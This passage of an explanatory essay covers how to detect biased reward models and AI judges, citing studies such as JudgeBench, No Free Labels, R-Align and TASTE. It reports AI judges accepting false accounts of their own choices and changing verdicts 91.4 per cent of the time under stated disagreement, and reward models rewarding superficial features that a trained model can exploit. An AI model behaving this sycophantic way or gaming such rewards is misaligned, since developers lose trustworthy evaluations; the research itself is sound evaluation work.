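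People probably noticed more swaps than the figure suggests. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the answer was not the one they had chosen, and the page no longer displayed the alternative. Some justifications fitted the original choice better than the swapped answer, and 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment still shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence that an annotator had a settled preference, but not that existing labels are wrong, since nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation.

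In a second experiment, Wu repeated this with fifteen AI judges. Each chose the answer it judged better in 200 pairs, and Wu then thanked it for choosing the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the judges accepted the false report at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33.0 per cent. Their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, so they could look it up. When Wu had them give only a verdict at first, four judges accepted the false report significantly more often, and the rate for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

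Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu described the judge's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical judge changed its verdict 91.4 per cent of the time. This figure covers thirteen of the fifteen judges, because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. The fifteen included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind today's best models, so the exact rates may not hold for newer judges. But a verdict that changes when someone expresses an opinion is a poor substitute for a human label, unless the developer keeps opinions from reaching the judge.

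For the third experiment, Wu took about 160,000 labelled pairs from a public dataset released by Anthropic and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in varying proportions of them, from none to half. Wu trained two types of reward model on the results and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs. Swapping 16.3 per cent of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for the smaller type, while halving it for the larger type took 32.6 per cent. Accuracy, meaning how often the chosen answer scored higher, hardly changed at first. With a tenth of the labels swapped, it fell by 0.9 percentage points for the smaller type.

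The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this pattern. If people choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives a score gap of 2.20. Swapping 30 per cent of the labels at random means A wins only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of the time, and the gap shrinks to 0.66. A still scores higher, so a test that checks only the order doesn't detect the change. Close calls have much less room for error. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps left almost nothing useful, but swapping those on the 30 per cent with the largest gaps did little damage. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were also least consistent about close calls.

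Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped picked answers no better than random picks, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. Its score for the winning answer still rose as the number of candidates grew. The highest of 64 random numbers will usually exceed the highest of four, so the rise is not evidence that the answers got better.

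## How a reward model or AI judge could be shown to be abnormal

Wu knew which training labels were wrong, having swapped them on purpose. A developer with a finished reward model has no such record. Suppose her model gives long answers higher scores than its users would. Like Ann, she has three options: look for conflicts among the model's scores, compare those scores with other judges' verdicts, or find an outside test.

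### Conflicts among a judge's own verdicts

A developer can test an AI judge that compares two answers by showing it the same pair in the opposite order. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), asked AI models which of two research proposals was better, and found that reversing the order changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models most sensitive to order also tended to agree least with human experts, even though the researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders. So the test seems to be evidence of a judge's general quality.

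A reward model can't fail this check, because it scores each answer separately. Its scores can't form a cycle either, and it gives an answer the same score every time unless someone adds randomness. It passes all three checks because of how it is built, whatever it learned in training.

Suppose the developer's reward model in effect computes:

*score = quality + 0.01 × number of words*

The long answer about necklaces had 356 words and the short one 53, so the reward model gives the long one a bonus of 3.03 points. If the short answer's quality is 1 point higher, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that 73 per cent of people would choose it. But the reward model scores the long answer 2.03 points higher, so every time it compares the two, it wrongly predicts that 88 per cent would choose the long one.

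*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bias of this kind, in the opposite direction. Researchers often use a language model to score an answer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each token (a word or part of a word). These logarithms are never positive, so extra tokens tend to lower the total. If every token has a probability of one half, an answer of 10 tokens scores −6.9 and one of 20 tokens scores −13.9. Most of the models that Franzone and colleagues tested favoured shorter answers, and were better at recognising concise answers than complete ones. Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes the direct effect of length. The researchers could find the cause of this bias in the scoring formula, but a bias that a reward model has learned from its labels is spread over millions of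 parameters.

Checks on human annotators have the same limit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose monitoring annotators by their consistency with themselves, because people may legitimately prefer different answers and an expert's label would penalise them for it. In their model, an annotator either attends to a pair or picks at random. Suppose that she attends to a share *η* of pairs and has a firm preference about each. The chance that she labels the same pair the same way twice is then:

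*η² + (1 − η²)/2 = (1 + η²)/2*

If she attends to 80 per cent of pairs, her labels match 82 per cent of the time. Someone who always carefully picks the longer answer matches herself perfectly. The method measures how carefully someone labels, as Liu and colleagues intended, but it doesn't show whether her taste is unusual.

A judge's stated confidence is sometimes more informative. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested was far less accurate on the sentences where it was least confident, so low confidence was a useful warning. High confidence is less reassuring, since the length-biased reward model gives the wrong necklace answer 88 per cent. The developer could check how often people choose the answers that the model scores at 88 per cent, but then people's choices, rather than the model's confidence, would reveal the error.

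She could also train five reward models from different random starting points and see where their scores diverge. If one answer really is better, a split among the five shows that some of them are wrong. This is a sensible way to find answers that the training labels did not settle. But if hurried annotators favoured long answers throughout the training data, all five models will probably learn to favour them and agree about the necklaces. The developer then can't detect the bias with any check that uses only the models and their shared data. Similarly, a stable belief in Egan's argument survives every change that its holder would welcome.

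### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Comparing a judge with other judges raises the question of which to trust. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each judge's accuracy from the judges' verdicts alone.

In a simple version with two possible answers, each judge is right with some fixed probability *p*, and the judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

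*agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

Let *q* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. The equation then becomes:

*2 × agreement − 1 = q₁q₂*

Suppose that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of pairs, judges 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *q₁*² = 0.64, so *q₁* is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic gives 80 per cent for judge 2 and 70 per cent for judge 3.

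Dawid and Skene's own procedure uses the full pattern of votes. It usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each pair as the right answer and estimating each judge's accuracy against those verdicts. It then re-estimates the right answers, giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If the two answers are equally likely to be right, the vote of a judge with accuracy *p* has a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the example, the votes of judges 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so judges 2 and 3 together only just outvote judge 1.

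Agreement rates alone can't show whether the judges are usually right or usually wrong, because the equation *q₁*² = 0.64 has a second solution, *q₁* = −0.8. On this solution, the three judges are right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, and every answer that looked right is wrong, but the agreement rates are the same. For judges 1 and 2, for example, the rate is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, as before.

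More data cannot help. Let *π* be the probability that answer A is the right one. The chance that judges 1 and 2 vote for A while judge 3 votes for B is:

*π · p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + (1 − π) · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃*

Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" throughout turns *π* into 1 − *π* and every *p* into 1 − *p*. The two terms change places and their sum stays the same. This happens for every possible pattern of votes and any number of judges, so both solutions fit the data equally well. Choosing between them requires assuming that most of the judges are right more often than not, an assumption the method builds in by starting from the majority verdict.

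### Who is on the panel

For matters of taste, a response-dependent account can justify the assumption. If the better answer is whichever one most people in the normal population would choose in standard conditions, then a person drawn at random from that population and judging in those conditions is, by definition, more likely than not to choose it, unless the population is evenly split. Some people may still be wrong most of the time, and a small panel may include several of them, but the population as a whole can't be wrong most of the time. The solution in which nearly everyone is wrong about the necklaces therefore describes an impossible situation.

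If the panel consists of other AI models, the assumption that most of them track people's responses well is not true by definition. People's responses define which answer is better, and the models only track those responses, so most of them could do it badly. The assumption may well be reasonable, but somebody has to check it.

Suppose that judges K, L and M compare 100 pairs of answers. People prefer the longer answer in 70 pairs and the shorter one in the other 30. K and L always pick the longer answer, perhaps because they learned from the same data. M always picks the one that people prefer. K and L agree with each other on all 100 pairs, and each agrees with M on 70. The three products are therefore 1, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives the following estimates:

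| Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement with the panel's majority | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| L | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| M | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The method marks M as the abnormal judge, although M is the only one that always matches people's preferences. Swapping the labels doesn't correct this, since it gives accuracies of 0, 0 and 30 per cent. The method fails because it assumes the judges make mistakes independently. If K and L were independently wrong on 30 per cent of pairs each, both would be wrong on about 9 pairs in 100, but they are both wrong on 30. Adding more judges that learned from the same data would make the false result look even more certain.

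If K, L and M were instead three people who fairly represented the population, the same votes would mean that most people prefer the longer answer in all 100 pairs, so M's taste would be abnormal. The votes alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

### How often AI judges share errors

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) compares models on 80 pairs of research directions and classes each verdict as aligned with the human choice, divergent from it or unstable. On average, two models' verdicts fell into the same class on 61.9 per cent of the pairs, and both diverged on 15.6 per cent. Two independent judges would both diverge that often if each diverged on about 39 per cent of pairs, since 0.39 × 0.39 is roughly 0.15. If the models diverged less often than that, their divergences overlapped more than chance would explain.

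Such overlap has at least two possible causes. The models may share a fault, or the human choice in some pairs may have been unusual, so that most judges, human or AI, would reject it. Only further human judgments could distinguish between these causes.

Other results also suggest that AI judges err in similar directions. All three judges that Jha tested agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, found that five leading reward models scored between 59 and 64 per cent, and suggest that the scores are close because the models trained on similar public datasets. The close scores are weaker evidence, because two models can get the same score by making different mistakes.

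Researchers nevertheless use agreement among AI judges to check their labels. Franzone and colleagues had four AI judges label 2,400 answers to legal questions and used one judge's labels to decide which answer in each pair was better. When they rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7 per cent kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2 per cent reversed, so the choice of judge made little difference. An error shared by all four would produce the same figures, but it is less likely here than in matters of taste because the judges had the relevant legal passages and a reference answer.

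### Questions whose answers can be checked

For some questions, neither people's preferences nor a panel's verdict determines which answer is right. Tan and colleagues collected such questions from examinations, logic puzzles, and mathematics and programming contests, each with an answer key or an automatic check. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair in their benchmark, JudgeBench, contains one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Both answers come from the same model, so a judge can't easily tell them apart by style. Of the 350 pairs, 154 are on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

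Each judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the right answer twice, or picks it once and calls a tie once. If it picks a different answer each time, the pair counts as wrong. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores about 25 per cent, so a score below 50 per cent is not evidence that a judge prefers wrong answers. PandaLM, a model trained specifically for judging, scored 13 per cent, perhaps because it contradicted itself or called ties on most pairs.

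GPT-4o scored 51 per cent with a simple prompt and 57 per cent when the prompt told it to work out its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64 per cent, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 81 per cent. These are old models, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since trained a fairly small reward model that reached 82 per cent (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*).

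Tan and colleagues also made 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead of GPT-4o's. Claude's score fell from 64.3 per cent to 44.8 per cent when it judged its own answers. The new pairs were harder in general, since the other models' scores fell too, but Claude's fell by far the most. This is probably because a model that produces a wrong solution will often also judge it to be correct. When Tan and colleagues had models solve the original questions, Claude solved 64.6 per cent, almost the same as its score for judging GPT-4o's answers.

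This kind of test is the closest equivalent to the marked cloth that would have settled Isaac Dickinson's question. A judge that fails it has made mistakes, whatever the majority thinks. But a judge could pick the right proof every time and still favour long answers about necklaces, which the test would not detect because no answer key covers them.

### Fresh labels from people

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested AI judges against new expert labels. Professionals in business and finance wrote 160 questions about their field, with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, MT-Bench. They then collected 1,200 answers from six language models. Each answer received three expert labels, and the researchers excluded the 14 per cent without a clear consensus.

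To reduce inconsistency, the researchers took the majority of five attempts as each verdict. When a judge compared two answers, they ran the comparison in both orders and counted a contradiction as a tie. Even so, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges had been able to answer themselves.

Krumdick and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When GPT-4o compared answers to questions it had got wrong, using its own answer as a reference lowered its kappa from 0.86 to 0.16. Using an expert's answer instead removed much of the problem. On a set of questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with experts was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

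So the judges follow their reference even when it is wrong, and references written by other models can be wrong quite often. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers in MT-Bench that the researchers checked, 15 were incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. The judges in this study were weak by today's standards. Newer judges can answer more of the questions, but the pattern fits JudgeBench, and there seems to be no reason for it to disappear on questions that are too hard for them.

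Fresh labels are even more important for matters of taste, because people's responses are then the standard of correctness and not just good evidence of it. They can also show whether a judge's errors are systematic. Suppose the developer asks people about 50 new pairs, and judge K disagrees with them on 15, choosing the longer answer in all 15. If K's errors were equally likely to favour either answer, this would happen only about once in 33,000 trials. K's agreement rate of 70 per cent would not, by itself, show the cause of the disagreements.

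The new labels also have to come from suitable people in suitable conditions. If the developer hires the same hurried annotators who favoured length, K will appear normal.

### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

Some AI judges and reward models write out their reasons before they give a verdict. Wang and colleagues tested whether those reasons match people's. They used a dataset in which experts had explained their preferences, and GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate points. Nineteen models judged the same pairs and listed their top reasons, and another model counted how many of the experts' points each list contained. Each reason could match only one point, so that a vague reason would not be counted several times.

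In one example, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini all preferred the second response. The experts did so partly because the first broke the limit and left out the product's name. The reasons from o3 included both faults and matched three of the experts' four points. The reasons from o3-mini were the second response's emoji and a heading that promised to keep to the limit, and they matched none of the experts' points.

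Across the whole test, o3-mini picked the preferred answer about as often as o3, but its reasons matched the experts' almost 50 per cent less. The best models matched about 40 per cent of the experts' points. That figure may understate how good their reasons were, since two people who prefer the same answer will not always list the same points. A model can also miss a point without giving a bad reason, although praising a heading for a promise that nobody has checked is clearly a bad reason.

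When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only to pick the preferred answer, the share of its reasons that cited specific evidence from the answers fell from 93.6 per cent to 45.4 per cent. The rest were vague claims, for example that one answer was more detailed. A second version was rewarded only if it picked the right answer and gave matching reasons, and 98.7 per cent of its reasons cited evidence.

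The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model and compared the results on a public test. On creative writing, the language model scored 69.1 per cent when trained with the second version and 62.0 per cent with the first. On difficult general requests, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. It compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three standard tests. But when RRM-32B gave the right verdict, its reasons failed to match the reference reasons in 37 to 62 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same language model. Rewards rose in both cases, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B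 also improved on separate tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Suppose someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model prefers the sympathetic reply because it has a bulleted list. The verdict is right, but a language model trained with this reward model can earn more reward by adding lists than by being sympathetic.

Across seven reward models, accuracy on one of the tests had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of the language models they trained, compared with 0.95 for the share of verdicts with both the right answer and matching reasons. Much of this difference is due to one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published averages are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still predicts performance better, but six reward models are too few to show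 by how much.

The test is also partly circular, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. For one dataset it summarised people's comments, but for the other two it had only the preferred answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons on all three, between 1.6 and 5.6 per cent. A model that reasoned well but differently from Gemini would look abnormal.

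Written reasons do not always show what produced a verdict. People in Wu's experiment fluently defended choices they had not made, and a model may likewise write reasons to fit a verdict that has other causes. But written reasons seem to contain some information about how a reward model will behave in training that the verdicts alone did not provide.

### Judging research proposals

TASTE is a harder test, because the experts often disagree. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each one, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

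Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, the figure was 68 per cent for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence. Neither confidence nor discussion was enough alone. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident preferences whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with 77 per cent of the labels. The restriction resembles applying the equation for colour only where normal observers agree.

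Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers had disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct those mistakes. In another 21 per cent they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, which looks more like a difference in taste.

The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent. With 92 pairs, guessing would produce a score between about 40 and 60 per cent roughly 19 times out of 20. If all 19 models had guessed once on each pair, the best would have scored about 60 per cent on average. Baig and colleagues averaged over two prompts and both orders, which should reduce the role of luck somewhat. Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 per cent as it used more reasoning, with a similar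 improvement when it scored proposals one at a time. It probably has a little real ability at this task. In Sarah Wang's rerun in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so there is no sign of rapid progress.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the expert researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. This is a fair complaint about the standard conditions, because more time might change both the experts' verdicts and the models'.

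The experts' preferences also probably don't determine which proposal is better. Baig and colleagues score the models by agreement with people because nobody has an answer key. But experts can presumably be wrong about whether a research project would produce something useful, and 23 per cent of their disagreements were about what would happen, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. A model that disagrees with them might therefore be right, as the kinsmen in Hume's story were about the wine. Nothing in the results suggests that this usually explains the disagreement, and the models' sensitivity to order suggests that it doesn't.

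### Looking for a particular bias

Each test would treat the developer's length-biased reward model differently:

| Test | When it would reveal the bias | When it would miss the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or reordering pairs | Only if the bias varies between attempts | If the bias is steady |
| Comparing separately trained models | If they learned different biases | If they learned the same one |
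| Comparing with a panel of AI judges | If most of the panel lacks the bias | If most of the panel shares it |
| Questions with an answer key | If wrong answers are often longer | If the bias affects only matters of taste |
| Fresh human labels | If suitable people judge enough pairs | If the annotators share the bias |
| Reading the reasons | If they mention length | If they are absent or were made up to fit |

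The developer can test directly whether the reward model favors longer answers, but only if she already suspects that it does. She takes answers that people have judged, adds sentences that contribute nothing, checks with a few people that the padding doesn't improve the answers, and scores them again. If the scores rise, the error is in the reward model. Hume's method with the bad critic also began from clear cases like these.

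A judge's written reasons can help with that. Each proposal in TASTE answered a question about a research problem, and the instructions told judges not to focus on how well it answered the question. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that many focused on this anyway. For pairs written in answer to the same question, this seemed to drive 42 per cent of the predictions. When the researchers removed the question and reran the models on the 18 pairs of that kind, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. That is only about three more pairs judged correctly, but it supports what the explanations had suggested.
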